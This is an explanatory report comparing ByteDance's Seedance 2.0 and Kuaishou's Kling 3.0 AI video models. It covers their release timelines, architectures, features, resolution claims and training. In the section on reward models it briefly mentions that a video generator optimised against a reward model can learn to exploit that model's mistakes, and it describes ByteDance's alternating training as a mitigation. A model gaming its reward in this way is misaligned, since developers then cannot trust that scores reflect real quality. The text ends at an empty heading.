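# ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 in China's AI video market

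## The two companies, their earlier models and how AI video generation works

Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 are AI models that generate short videos with sound. A user types a description, or supplies pictures, clips and recordings, and the model produces up to 15 seconds of footage. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, makes Seedance. Kuaishou, a smaller Beijing company with a competing short-video app, makes Kling. The two versions came out within days of each other in February 2026, and both companies have released newer ones since.

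### Two rivals in short video

Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded ByteDance in 2012. Its apps Douyin, in China, and TikTok, abroad, show users an endless feed of clips that an algorithm picks. ByteDance also owns a video editor, Jianying (CapCut abroad), and a chatbot, Doubao. In January 2026 it gave up majority control of TikTok's American business and kept 19.9 percent of the new joint venture, according to AFP's *AI videos create buzz for ByteDance after US TikTok deal* (2026).

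Kuaishou was founded in 2011 and has a little over 400 million daily users. Morningstar's *Kuaishou Technology* lists Douyin as a primary competitor and puts advertising at about half of Kuaishou's revenue. Kuaishou also earns money from virtual gifts that viewers buy for livestream hosts and from commissions on goods that sellers show in their videos. In August 2026, people spent 25 percent more time on Douyin than a year earlier and 16 percent less on Kuaishou, according to figures from the bank Nomura cited in DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* (2026). The same article puts ByteDance's planned capital spending at around 200 billion yuan a year, nearly eight times Kuaishou's.

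Advertising is a large part of why companies like these build video models. Cheap generated clips let merchants who could never afford a film shoot advertise, and the platforms sell them the ad space. Kuaishou's system can already generate new clips automatically when an advertiser's existing ones are a poor match for a viewer's interests, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). Demand looks similar outside China. Vincent Yang, whose company Firework supplies video technology to shopping websites, told the Financial Times for *Chinese AI groups pull ahead of US rivals in video generation race* that one retailer had asked for 100,000 product videos.

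Kuaishou also makes money from AI short dramas, which are serials of very short episodes that studios make largely with AI video. It can sell a studio the video tool, carry the finished series on its app and sell the studio advertising to promote it. By September 2026, the number of short dramas active on the app each day had grown more than 350 percent since January, and marketing spending by such studios had more than doubled in a year. 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026) judged short drama to be the part of Kuaishou's AI work closest to producing income. Kuaishou's advertising business as a whole still shrank by 11 percent in the third quarter.

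The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that both companies train on vast libraries of short-form video, and that competitors struggle to match them because video is harder to scrape at scale than text. According to the newsletter Tech Buzz China, another advantage is that a company with its own creators can release a model to them, watch how they use it and improve it from the results.

This explanation is plausible but hard to check. ByteDance's technical report *Seedance 1.0* (2025) says the training video came from "diverse public and licensed repositories" and does not name Douyin. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes that the company has disclosed neither the training data nor the architecture of Seedance 2.0. The evidence from competitors is mixed. Google, which owns YouTube, also has a strong model in Veo. But OpenAI had no such library when it built Sora, and Tech Buzz China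 rates Sora's output above that of its Chinese competitors, though the Financial Times does not share that ranking. Owning a video platform probably helps a good deal without being strictly necessary.

### From Kling 1.0 and Seedance 1.0 to December 2025

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024, and Chinese companies responded within months. Caixin (2025) dates ByteDance's first tool to March 2024 and Kuaishou's to June. ByteDance's image and video app Jimeng (Dreamina abroad) followed in July, according to a second Caixin article (2025). Kuaishou put chatbots aside to concentrate on video, while ByteDance pursued both, according to the same article.

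Kuaishou opened Kling to testers in June 2024 through its editing app, KuaiYing. Version 1.6 came in December 2024, 2.0 in April 2025 and 2.5 Turbo in September 2025. Two later models laid most of the groundwork for Kling 3.0. Kling O1 contributed its version of "Elements", a feature for keeping characters and objects consistent using reference material. Kling 2.6, which Kuaishou released on 3 December 2025, added sound. Until then, users usually generated silent footage and dubbed it in separate software. According to Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches Video 2.6 Model with "Simultaneous Audio-Visual Generation" Capability* (2025), the new model produced speech, sound effects and background noise in the same pass as the picture, for clips of up to ten seconds, with voices in Chinese and English.

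Seedance started a year later than Kling. ByteDance published its report on version 1.0 on 11 June 2025, according to *TREND-10K* (2026), a paper on a video-quality dataset. Seedance 1.0 had no sound, but it could put several camera shots into one clip, and it was fast, taking 41.4 seconds to generate five seconds of high-definition video on an Nvidia L20 processor. Seedance 1.5 pro, released on 16 December 2025, generated sound and picture together.

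The two companies added synchronised sound within two weeks of each other, although they had started a year apart. Neither yet had a single model that combined sound, several shots and flexible use of reference material, which both aimed for in February.

### How a video model makes a clip

Kling and the published versions of Seedance are diffusion transformers. The description of Seedance 1.0 is detailed enough to show how the model makes a clip from start to finish.

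Raw video is enormous and mostly redundant, since one frame looks much like the next, so the first step is to compress it. A network called a variational autoencoder learns to turn video into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and to rebuild the pictures from that grid. In Seedance 1.0, the latent has about a quarter as many time steps as the video has frames, and a sixteenth as many positions along each side of the picture. Each position holds 48 numbers, where a pixel holds three. The latent therefore contains 48 / (3 × 4 × 16 × 16), or one sixty-fourth, as many numbers as the original. The model generates video in this compressed form, which limits quality because the finished clip cannot contain detail the autoencoder cannot rebuild.

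The second component is a network that removes noise. During training, engineers take the latent of a real clip, z₀, and mix it with random noise, ε, in varying proportions:

z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

At t = 0 the clip is intact, and at t = 1 only noise remains. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a caption, and learns to estimate ε − z₀, the direction from the clip to the noise. Stable Diffusion 3, an image model whose building blocks ByteDance adapted, uses this method. Other diffusion models mix differently, but the idea is the same. To make a new clip, the program starts with pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps in the opposite direction until it reaches t = 0. The repeated estimates create a clip rather than uncover an existing one, and the broad layout generally settles early and the fine texture late. Each step requires another run through a large network, so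 ByteDance also trained the model to use far fewer steps. Together with other optimisations, this made it more than ten times faster.

The prompt steers the process, which would otherwise produce an arbitrary plausible video. A language model first rewrites the user's request as a long, detailed caption like those the video model was trained on. A text encoder then turns the caption into tokens, the units a transformer processes. Each position in the latent is also a token. Through a mechanism called attention, the transformer updates every token based on the others, so the words "red coat" can influence the part of the picture where the coat belongs. Generating a clip from a prompt alone is called text-to-video.

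In image-to-video, the user also supplies a picture, usually as the opening frame. Seedance 1.0 places this clean frame next to the noisy ones and uses a mask to mark which frames to treat as given. In reference-to-video, the user supplies images, clips or sounds that show the model something to imitate, such as a face, a camera movement or a voice. The supplied material need not appear in the result.

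Seedance 1.0 ran this procedure at 480p. A second diffusion model then enlarged the clip to 720p or 1080p and filled in detail.

### Why length, consistency and sound are hard

Longer clips require much more computation. With Seedance 1.0's compression, a five-second clip at 24 frames a second, 864 pixels wide and 480 high, becomes 31 time steps of 1,620 positions each, or about 50,000 tokens. A 15-second clip has about 147,000. If attention compares every token with every other, tripling the length requires almost nine times as many comparisons. Kuaishou has described Kling as using a computationally efficient form of this full attention. ByteDance reduced the computation in Seedance 1.0 by alternating between layers that compare positions within a frame and layers that compare small windows of the picture across time. Training data also limits length. ByteDance cut its source videos into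 clips of at most 12 seconds, so the model had no examples longer than that to learn from.

Characters are hard to keep consistent because the model has no separate record of who is in the scene. A face stays the same only to the extent that attention links its tokens across frames, and fast movement weakens that link. "Most AI models start to wobble or drift when things move fast," the filmmaker George Won told the Financial Times. Some models make this less noticeable by moving everything slowly. ByteDance's researchers saw this in several leading systems while testing their own. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes how they responded by scoring clips for liveliness as well as stability.

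The problem is worse in a multi-shot clip, which contains several camera shots with cuts between them. The angle, distance and background may all change at a cut, so the model cannot simply continue from the previous frame, but the viewer must still recognise the same person in the same coat. Seedance 1.0 learned to handle this from training clips that kept their cuts and had a separate caption for each shot.

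A model with native audio generates sound and picture in one pass, and the two must match in time. In Seedance 1.5 pro, two parallel branches of the network do this, and a module passes information between them so that the voice and lip movements develop together. Viewers quickly notice small errors in timing. ByteDance's evaluators looked for failures such as speech from a character whose mouth stays shut and sound effects that don't match the event on screen. When a scene has two or more speakers, the model must also match each line to the right speaker. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) lists lip-sync errors in such scenes among the next version's remaining faults, and also reports room for improvement in keeping several subjects consistent.

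### The calendar of February 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 4 February | Kling AI announces Kling 3.0 on X, with early access for top-tier subscribers |
| Thursday 5 February | Kling AI issues a press release from Beijing |
| Friday 6 February | Kuaishou, the parent company, issues its own release from Hong Kong |
| 7–8 February (weekend) | ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 to a limited group of users in China |
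| Monday 9 February | Seedance clips circulate worldwide; shares in Chinese media and AI companies jump |
| Thursday 12 February | ByteDance publishes its official launch post |
| Friday 13 February | Disney sends ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter |
| Monday 16 February | ByteDance promises stronger safeguards, on the eve of the Lunar New Year |

Published accounts disagree about several of these dates, but Kling's are easy to reconcile. The post on X reproduced in ForkLog's *Sora rival masters complex video editing* is dated 4 February. Kling AI (2026) issued its press release on the 5th, and Kuaishou, a company listed in Hong Kong, issued a nearly identical one under its own name on the 6th, which appears in Bernama's *KLING AI LAUNCHES 3.0 MODEL* (2026). None of these dates marks a general release, because only "Ultra" subscribers could use the model at first. The Decoder's *Chinese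 AI video model Kling 3.0 takes another step* found no official details about when others would get it.

Seedance 2.0's release is harder to date because ByteDance released the model quietly before announcing it. Asia Society's weekly briefing, *China 5*, gives 7 February. *ByteDance launch of next-gen AI video model boosts Chinese tech stocks* (Cheng, 2026) reports that a "pre-release version" appeared on Sunday the 8th. An automatic summary attached to Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model, Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026) gives the 9th, which seems to be the day the stock market reacted. Trivium China's *ByteDance’s seedance 2.0 sets a new bar in AI video* (2026) describes a quiet rollout "over the weekend" to a limited group, which fits both of the earlier dates. "Around 7 February" is about as precise as the evidence allows. The official launch date is firmer, since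 ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) is dated 12 February, although it also refers to a model the company had "recently launched".

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 after Kuaishou announced Kling 3.0, but the model's identifier suggests it was ready earlier. On ByteDance's cloud service, the identifier ends in 260128. The identifier for Seedance 1.5 pro ended in 251215, and ByteDance released that model on 16 December 2025, so the digits appear to be a date. If they are, ByteDance had this version of Seedance 2.0 ready on 28 January, a week before Kuaishou's announcement. The announcement may still have affected when ByteDance released it. Both companies also had a reason to hurry before the Lunar New Year, when hundreds of millions of people spend long hours on their phones. The Asia Society briefing calls the festival the most valuable window for Chinese technology companies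 to win users for their AI services and get new products noticed.

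## Kling 3.0: what Kuaishou released and how it works

Kling 3.0 is a family of four models. Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni generate video, and Image 3.0 and Image 3.0 Omni generate still pictures. The video models combine two lines Kuaishou had developed in parallel. Kling 2.6 could generate sound. Kling O1, which Kuaishou released on 1 December 2025, was silent but could work from reference material and edit existing footage. Video 3.0 succeeds 2.6 and Video 3.0 Omni succeeds O1, and each gained much of what the other line could do.

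The two video models therefore overlap a good deal, and Kuaishou's own documents don't separate them consistently. Kling AI's press release presents shot-by-shot storyboards as a feature of Omni, but its *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026) lists them for Video 3.0 too. The models differ mainly in what a user can supply. Video 3.0 works from a prompt or an opening picture, to which the user can attach saved characters and objects. Omni also accepts reference images that don't have to be the opening frame, and a video to edit or imitate. Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni Model User Guide* (2026) gives the limits on these inputs.

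| At launch | Video 3.0 | Video 3.0 Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Successor to | Video 2.6 | Video O1 |
| Clip length | 3 to 15 seconds | Up to 15 seconds |
| Storyboards | Automatic or custom | Automatic or custom |
| Reference material | Opening frame plus saved characters or objects | Up to 7 images, characters or objects; or 1 video plus up to 4 of these |
| Editing of existing video | No | Yes |
| Native audio | Yes | Yes, unless the user supplies a video |
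| Resolution | 720p or 1080p | 720p or 1080p |

Users can prepare this reference material with the image models by generating a character or a set as a still and then giving it to a video model. Kuaishou followed these models in November 2026 with Image 4.0, which generates pictures in 8K, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026).

Kuaishou gave early access to all four models only to Ultra subscribers abroad and "black gold" members in China. Huanqiu's *可灵3.0系列模型正式上线 真实感和叙事能力全面升级* reported that a full release would follow soon. According to The Decoder, the YouTube channel Theoretically Media, which had early access, expected the other tiers to get the model within a week.

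### Shots, characters and speech

A clip can last from 3 to 15 seconds, up from a maximum of ten for both predecessors. (Kling 4.0, launched in October 2026, doubled the limit to 30 seconds, according to 杨 (2026), in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线*.) By default, Video 3.0 generates a single shot. If the user turns on "Multi-Shot", the model sets the cuts, framing and camera angles based on the prompt, though it may still produce one continuous shot if that suits the scene better. "Custom Multi-Shot" lets the user set the number of shots and the length and content of each. Kling AI advises users to write down the duration, framing, action, dialogue and camera movement for every shot. Adobe, which offers Kling in Firefly, lists a maximum of six camera cuts per clip.

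To keep faces from changing between shots, Kuaishou lets users save a character or object as an "element" and reuse it across clips. Users make an element from two to four pictures or, for a character, from a video of three to eight seconds. The element gives the model the same reference material for every shot.

An opening frame alone cannot do this, because it shows a person from only one side. In one of Kling AI's demonstrations, the camera moves around to the front of a girl, who then lifts her head and smiles. Without an attached element, which supplies other views of her, the model has to infer whatever the opening frame hides. The guides support the claim of better consistency with selected clips like this one and give no measurements.

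A character element can also include a voice, which the system extracts from the video or from a separate recording. (The Omni guide gives the recording's minimum length as three seconds in one place and five in another.) In a serial, a consistent voice across episodes may matter as much as a consistent face.

Video 3.0 generates speech in Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, and characters can switch languages within a scene. It translates dialogue in any other language into English. The user can ask for American, British or Indian English, or for several kinds of Chinese, including Cantonese, Sichuanese and north-eastern dialect. The user controls who speaks by naming the character before each line. According to Kling AI, 3.0 can handle scenes with three or more speakers, which 2.6 could not.

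Kling 3.0 retains the start and end frames feature from 2.6. The user supplies the first and last pictures, and the model generates the movement between them. Users can also make sequences longer than the 15-second limit by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. Another feature, aimed at advertisers, keeps lettering, such as the brand name on a bottle or a shirt, legible when the camera moves.

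Omni is the model that edits video by instruction. The user uploads a clip and describes the change, such as removing a passer-by, replacing the background, changing the weather or turning the scene into claymation. Omni can also use the clip as a reference to generate the next or previous shot, show the scene from another angle, or transfer a movement to a different character.

These functions work as they did in O1. At launch, uploaded clips could be no longer than ten seconds, and Omni could not generate sound for any job that included one. According to Atlas Cloud's *Kling 3.0 Omni Upgrade*, an update on 17 June 2026 extended editing to 15-second clips and 4K. Atlas Cloud sells access to the model, so its page is weaker evidence than Kuaishou's own guides.

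### The 4K question

According to several descriptions, Kling 3.0 could generate 4K video from the start. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* lists Kling Video 3.0 Omni as supporting up to 4K at 60 frames a second. Atlas Cloud also dates 4K output to the February launch.

Both are almost certainly wrong about the date. Kling AI's guides to the two video models, dated 6 February, list only 720p and 1080p. The press release of the same day mentions 2K and 4K in its passage on the image models, which is probably where the confusion began. Kling AI (2026) dates 4K video, with frames of 3840 by 2160 pixels, to 23 April 2026, eleven weeks after the launch. Apiframe's later *Kling API*, a reseller's description of the model, lists a standard mode at 720p, a "pro" mode at 1080p and a separate 4K mode. None of these company documents gives a frame rate, so they don't support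 the figure of 60 frames a second.

### What Kuaishou has published about the technique

Kuaishou released Kling 3.0 without a technical report. Researchers still had little to cite nine months later, when *VideoBanana* (2026), a paper on editing video through conversation, cited a press release for 3.0. The closest thing to a technical account is the earlier *Kling-Omni Technical Report* by Chen, Ci, Du and colleagues (2025), which describes the model Kuaishou sold as O1.

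Much of O1's design probably carried over. Kling AI calls Video 3.0 Omni an upgrade of O1, and according to the press release, the whole 3.0 series uses the same framework, "Multi-modal Visual Language". This inference is safer for the general design than for particular numbers, and safer for Omni than for plain Video 3.0, which descends from 2.6. The Kling-Omni report does not describe how to generate sound, so it provides no basis for inferring how the 3.0 models do it.

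O1 has three parts that work in sequence: a language model that interprets the request, a generator that makes the video at low resolution, and a second video model that enlarges it. The user deals with one system, and one generator handles tasks that used to need separate models. Kuaishou markets O1 as a single architecture, and the survey that gave the 4K figure goes further, saying that understanding, generation and refinement happen in one shared space "rather than through sequential pipeline stages", but the report does not support this.

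#### Interpreting the request

The first part, the "Prompt Enhancer", is a language model that also accepts images and video. Like the language model in Seedance 1.0, it rewrites the user's request in the style of the training captions. It also adds what the user seems to have meant but didn't say.

Kuaishou trained the rewriter in two steps. It first learned from examples to reason about a request before rewriting it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded rewrites that were factually correct, plausible, rich in content and similar to the best training captions. Chen and colleagues report that this made videos livelier and more detailed, but they don't say by how much. Rewarding rich content probably also leads the rewriter to add things nobody asked for, and rewarding similarity to training captions may pull an unusual idea towards a more ordinary one.

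The enhancer is the part of O1 most likely to remain in 3.0. Kuaishou used a module of the same name in another model a month after the launch, as *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* (2026) describes.

#### One instruction made of words, pictures and video

Suppose a user uploads a clip of a woman walking and a photograph of a hat, and writes that she should wear the hat. An older system might have needed separate tools to find her head in each frame, insert the hat and smooth the result. O1's generator processes the words, the photograph and the clip together, so attention can link the word "hat" to the hat in the photograph and to where it belongs in the clip. This is what Kuaishou means by treating text and images as one language. Processing the inputs together also allows several changes in one pass, which avoids the errors that build up over repeated edits.

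The generator learned this by training first on captioned videos and some image-to-video tasks. It then trained on editing and reference tasks that combined text, images and clips in a single instruction, followed by a smaller set of especially good examples.

Training data for video editing is hard to find because people almost never film the same scene twice with only one detail changed, such as a jacket. Kuaishou used its own image-editing and video-understanding models to construct examples. For reference-to-video, it apparently took real footage as the desired result and derived the reference material from it. The model then learns to produce natural movement even though part of the input is artificial.

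In the last stage of training, O1 made several videos from the same request, each from different random noise. People picked the best and the worst, judging mainly by movement and whether the picture stayed coherent. Kuaishou then used these pairs in a method called direct preference optimisation to make the model more likely to produce videos like the ones people preferred.

The finished generator needed 150 passes through the network to make a clip. Kuaishou cut this to 10 by training a faster version to reach the same points along the path from noise to video in larger steps.

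#### Enlarging the picture

Full attention takes more computation at higher resolutions, just as it does for longer videos. A 4K frame has four times as many pixels as a 1080p frame and needs about sixteen times as many comparisons. Like Seedance 1.0, O1 avoids most of this computation by generating a low-resolution video first and enlarging it with a second diffusion model.

That second model compares tokens only within small blocks of the video. This alone would leave visible boundaries or mismatched detail, so every other layer shifts the blocks by half their width to let information cross the edges. The model also receives the user's original instruction and reference pictures, so it can sharpen a blurred face using detail from a photograph of that person, while an ordinary upscaler has only the blurred image.

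Reference material lengthens the sequence and slows generation. In the enlarging model, the reference tokens attend only to one another, so they don't change between denoising steps and the system can compute them once and cache them. Chen and colleagues report that caching roughly doubled O1's speed. Processing a reference video still takes a lot of computation, which may be why silent Omni clips cost twice as much per second when the user uploads a video.

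This second stage makes it hard to know what Kuaishou means by "native" 4K. When Kling AI announced the 4K mode, it said the detail comes directly from the generation phase, not from enlarging 720p or 1080p output. That could mean Kuaishou built a generator that works at full size, or that it counts a stage like O1's as part of generation, since that stage works on the compressed latent and not on a finished video. The practical question for users is whether faces change when the picture gets larger. In a testimonial that Kling AI chose for its own website, Wonder Studios, a production company that uses Kling, says they do not.

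#### Where the earlier report stops

Kuaishou tested O1 on more than 500 cases of its own design, and the raters did not know which model had made each video. On every criterion, O1 beat Google's Veo 3.1 at working from reference images and Runway's Aleph at editing. The result provides little evidence about 3.0 and none about Seedance, which was not in the comparison.

Kuaishou also has not explained how it trained Kling 3.0 to cut between shots. To teach O1 smooth movement, it removed training videos with abrupt scene changes or incoherent transitions. O1 could still turn a grid of storyboard pictures into a sequence, but Kling AI's comparison of the two models lists multi-shot generation as missing from O1 and new in 3.0. A model needs examples of good cuts to learn to plan them, so Kuaishou presumably changed its filters or added edited footage.

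Some of the report's demonstrations were experiments that users could not try. In one, a person drew arrows on a picture to show where a character should walk. In another, the system took GPS coordinates and set the scene at the Eiffel Tower. The 3.0 guides list neither feature.

### A 15-second dialogue in three shots

For example, a user might want a scene in which a sister and brother, Ana and Leo, are closing their family's restaurant for the night. The user chooses Omni, switches on native audio and Custom Multi-Shot, and sets the resolution to 1080p. Ana's element comes from a five-second phone video, which supplies her face and voice. Leo's comes from three photographs and a ten-second recording. The two elements and one picture of the dining room use three of the seven places for reference material.

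| Shot | What the user specifies | What the model fills in |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 seconds | Wide shot of the dining room in the picture. Ana stacks chairs while Leo counts the till. The camera stays still. | Where each of them stands, how they move, the sounds of chairs and coins |
| 2, 6 seconds | Close-up of Ana. She stops and says, "The buyer called again. He wants an answer tonight." | Her expression, when she starts to speak, the pause between the sentences |
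| 3, 5 seconds | View over Ana's shoulder. Leo shuts the till and says, "Then tell him no." The camera moves slowly closer. | Leo's tone, Ana's posture from behind, the part of the room that the picture does not show |

If 3.0 still works as O1 did, the Prompt Enhancer first expands these notes into a fuller description, perhaps adding dim light or a tired look on Ana's face. The generator then produces all three shots together, which lets attention connect Ana in the close-up with Ana in the wide shot. The enlarging stage sharpens the result using the reference pictures. Kuaishou has not published how the voices enter this process.

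The third shot is the most likely to go wrong. It shows a wall that isn't in the user's picture of the room, so the model has to generate one that suits the room in the first shot. The third shot also has two people in the frame, and the model must assign the line to Leo. A user who cares about the wall can add a second picture of the room, since four slots are still free.

With ordinary Multi-Shot, the user would write the scene as a paragraph and leave the cuts to the model, which might stay on Ana throughout or cut to Leo before she has finished. This is quicker and good enough for trying out an idea.

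Corrections were harder at launch. If Leo's hands looked wrong, the user could not upload the whole scene to Omni because it was five seconds over the limit, and the edited version would have had no newly generated sound. The user could generate the third shot again as a separate clip with the same elements and join it to the first two in an editing program. Running the full prompt again was simpler but replaced the two shots that had come out well.

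## Seedance 2.0: what ByteDance released and how it works

ByteDance put all its video features into one model, Seedance 2.0, while Kuaishou split its release into four. Seedance 2.0 can generate video from a prompt or an opening image, imitate reference material, and edit or extend existing footage. It can also generate sound when the user supplies a video, which Kling 3.0 Omni could not do at launch.

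ByteDance published its technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, in April 2026, two months after the launch. Most of the specification below comes from that report, and the list of aspect ratios comes from *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

| | Seedance 2.0 in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clip length | 4 to 15 seconds |
| Native resolution | 480p or 720p |
| Picture shapes | Six, from 21:9 (widescreen) to 9:16 (upright phone) |
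| Reference material | Up to 9 images, 3 video clips and 3 audio clips |
| Sound | Two channels, with speech, effects and music |
| Versions | Standard and Fast |

The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0* and Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* both give an overall maximum of twelve uploaded reference files, although the individual limits add up to fifteen.

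Two audio channels let a sound move from left to right with its source in the picture. ByteDance tested speech in Chinese and six other languages, including Indonesian and Portuguese, which Kling 3.0 would translate into English. The successor, Seedance 2.5, doubles the maximum clip length to 30 seconds, according to CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5*.

### 720p and the claims of 2K

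Some pages advertised a much higher resolution. *Seedance 2.0 Mastery*, an unofficial guide, lists "1080p/2K". ByteDance's launch post didn't mention resolution, so it didn't contradict these claims.

At least one service, Atlas Cloud, sells a version that enlarges Seedance's 720p output to 1080p or 2K with a separate program, FlashVSR. If 2K means 2560 by 1440 pixels, three of every four pixels come from the upscaler. Unlike Kling O1's enlarging stage, FlashVSR has no reference pictures to draw on for missing detail.

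It is harder to tell whether the 1080p output is native. By July 2026, the standard model had a 1080p setting, according to the reseller APIYI, and a later APIYI page also lists 4K. Fast and Mini, a cheaper version released in June, were limited to 720p. The higher settings look official rather than added by a reseller. But GMI Cloud sells 1080p under the same identifier the model had in February, which hints that ByteDance kept the same generator and added a stage that enlarges its output. Seedance 1.0 used such a stage for both 720p and 1080p, and ByteDance does not define "native", so even version 2.0's "native" 720p may involve some enlarging.

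At launch, Seedance 2.0's 720p frames had fewer than half the pixels of the 1080p frames that Kling 3.0 offered from the start.

### Telling the model what to copy

Seedance 1.5 pro accepted a prompt and a picture. Version 2.0 also lets the user upload reference files, mention each one in the prompt by a label, such as @Image1 or @Video1, and say what to take from it. In an example that The Decoder quotes, one image supplies the opening frame, a video supplies the camera movement, and three more images show what lies above, to the left and to the right.

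A subject reference determines who or what appears in the generated video. A picture is enough for appearance, while a reference video can supply both a face and a voice. Users can also combine a picture with a separate voice recording, but ByteDance found this much less reliable in its own tests, probably because a video shows how a particular face moves when it speaks, while the model has to infer that movement from a picture and a recording.

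Motion references cover the movement of bodies and of the camera. A director could film a walk through an empty room on a phone, upload the video and get the same camera path through a generated palace. With a visual-effects reference, a user might supply a clip of a statue crumbling into sand and ask for a perfume bottle to crumble the same way. The model has to separate the effect from the original object. A style reference, either an image or a video, transfers the general look, such as felt animation or oil painting.

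Seedance 2.0 can also use audio as a reference. In *Seedance 2.0 Complete Guide*, Barona suggests using it to time the video to music or for lip-sync. Kling 3.0's character elements could include a voice, but Kling AI's guides don't list a way to supply music for the video to follow.

Seedance 2.0 can even use a written plan as a reference. In one of ByteDance's launch examples, the first image is a page with a shooting script, including shot sizes, camera movements and text. Three other images show the character, the setting and the props, and ByteDance prompted the model to turn all four into a 15-second film. For the same job, Kling's Custom Multi-Shot uses a separate entry for each shot, which is more rigid but leaves less for the model to interpret.

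Relying on the prompt can create ambiguity because users can supply the same file for different purposes. A user might want the model to imitate, edit or extend a clip of a man running. Venice's *Seedance 2.0*, a reseller's guide, describes a single service that infers from the prompt's wording which of these the user wants. Novita's *Seedance 2.0* therefore advises users to state whether a file is a reference or the material to edit.

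For the Fast version, the reseller AI Router also requires reference videos to be 2 to 15 seconds long and in 480p or 720p. Someone with 4K footage from a phone would have to lower its resolution first.

### Changing and continuing existing footage

Editing changes part of an uploaded clip and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. The user can replace a character, alter an action, change the setting or apply a different style. Editing can be combined with a subject reference by supplying an image of the replacement, as in the prompt "put the woman in @Image1 in place of the man in @Video1". Users can't yet change only the soundtrack of an existing video.

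ByteDance found that its own model and the competitors it tested sometimes fail to make a requested edit, and sometimes also change things they should have left alone. The second fault may be worse in practice, since a user can easily miss a small change in the background.

ByteDance distinguishes between continuing a clip and extending it, though its launch post blurs the distinction. Continuation carries on the story, possibly in a new shot. Extension lengthens the existing shot without a visible join, and can add footage before or after the clip. In one long example from the launch post, a man on horseback gallops to a tree, breaks off two blossoms and presents them to a woman on a white horse. The prompt specifies the camera movement, the folk music and a shadow-puppet style as well as the action.

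Continuation tends to shift colours and sometimes omits or duplicates a character. Extension is the weakest of the reference tasks. Google's Veo 3.1 did it better in ByteDance's tests, although Veo can extend only videos it generated, while Seedance accepts any clip.

### How much ByteDance has disclosed about the mechanism

Almost all of the technical report is about evaluation. ByteDance describes the architecture there as "unified", "efficient" and "large-scale" but gives little more detail, and the launch post also calls it "sparse".

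"Sparse" could mean that each token passes through only part of the network, or that attention compares each token with only some of the others. Seedance 1.0 already used sparse attention to speed up generation. Either kind would greatly reduce computation. With Seedance 1.0's compression, full attention would need about five times as many comparisons for a 720p clip as for a 480p clip of the same length, and reference videos would probably add more comparisons.

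The best guide to anything more specific is *Seedance 1.5 pro*, the December 2025 paper on the previous version. It also describes the method only briefly, so some of the details below come from the fuller *Seedance 1.0* paper. ByteDance presents the three versions as one line of development, and the last two came out about two months apart, so the general approach probably carried over, though particular layers and settings may not have.

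#### Generating sound and picture together

Seedance 1.5 pro is a multimodal diffusion transformer. This design uses separate weights for each kind of data, because words and image patches need different processing, but it applies attention to all the tokens together.

ByteDance doesn't describe the internal design of the module that links the picture and sound branches. In general, linking such branches lets each influence the other while both are still noisy. If a door slams, the sound branch can place the bang at the moment the door meets its frame, and the picture branch can move the slam to fit the beat of the music. A program that dubs finished footage can only match the sound to the picture.

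ByteDance trained Seedance 1.5 pro on several tasks at once: generating video with sound from text, doing the same from an image, and generating silent video. The silent tasks presumably let ByteDance train on footage with good visuals but unusable sound.

Seedance 2.0 almost certainly still generates sound and picture jointly, since ByteDance says so. It is less clear whether the model still has two branches. In the launch post, ByteDance describes a move from "synchronized" generation in 1.5 to "unified" generation in 2.0, which might mean a single network. But ByteDance had already called the framework of 1.5 pro unified, and that model had two branches.

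The older papers are least useful for explaining how Seedance 2.0 handles references. The mask that Seedance 1.0 used for an opening picture would also work for extending a clip, because the supplied frames have a definite position in the result. A reference photograph of a face has no fixed position, since the face might appear in any frame or turn away from the camera. Seedance 2.0 must therefore handle references differently. It may feed the reference tokens into attention along with everything else, as Kling O1 did, but ByteDance has not confirmed this.

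#### Data and captions

A model can learn to synchronise sound with video only from clips whose sound belongs to the picture. When ByteDance selected data for 1.5 pro, it prioritised clips where sound and picture fit together and the movement was expressive. The need for matching sound may reduce the advantage of owning a short-video app, because many clips on such apps have a song or a voice-over laid on top and are of little use for learning how footsteps or speech should sound.

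To clean the video data for Seedance 1.0, ByteDance's software cropped out logos, watermarks and subtitles, and discarded clips that were blurred or had little motion. It kept only the best of any group of near-identical clips. It then sampled rare subjects and styles more often so that common ones did not dominate.

A captioning model described what changed in each clip, such as actions and camera movements, and what stayed the same, such as clothing and style. For 1.5 pro, the captions also covered sound. These captions affect what users can control, because a model is unlikely to follow a request for a Sichuanese accent or a particular camera movement if its training captions never described such things.

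#### Rewards for motion, looks and sound

After this training, ByteDance used reward models, networks that predict how people would rate a clip. Seedance 1.0 had three. The first checked whether the video matched the prompt and kept its structure, the second scored movement, and the third scored the beauty of individual frames.

ByteDance trained the three reward models on the choices of people who picked the best and worst of several clips on one quality at a time. The best clip also had to be at least as good as the worst on the other qualities. Without that condition, the motion model might have learned to favour lively clips with deformed limbs. ByteDance then adjusted the generator directly to raise the combined score from all three models. It found this more effective than direct preference optimisation, the method Kuaishou used for Kling O1.

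A generator optimised against a reward model can learn to exploit that model's mistakes. ByteDance trained the generator and the reward models in alternating rounds, which should limit this.

For 1.5 pro, the rewards covered motion, visual appeal and sound quality. When users combined a motion reference with an opening frame, Seedance 2.0 produced livelier movement than Kling 3.0 Omni but strayed further from the frame. If 2.0 was trained with similar rewards, a strong reward for motion may explain this difference.

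The report does disclose one step in tuning 2.0 itself. Evaluators tried to tell its clips from real footage, and ByteDance used their answers to improve how the videos look. The company has not published how often the evaluators were right.

#### Making it faster

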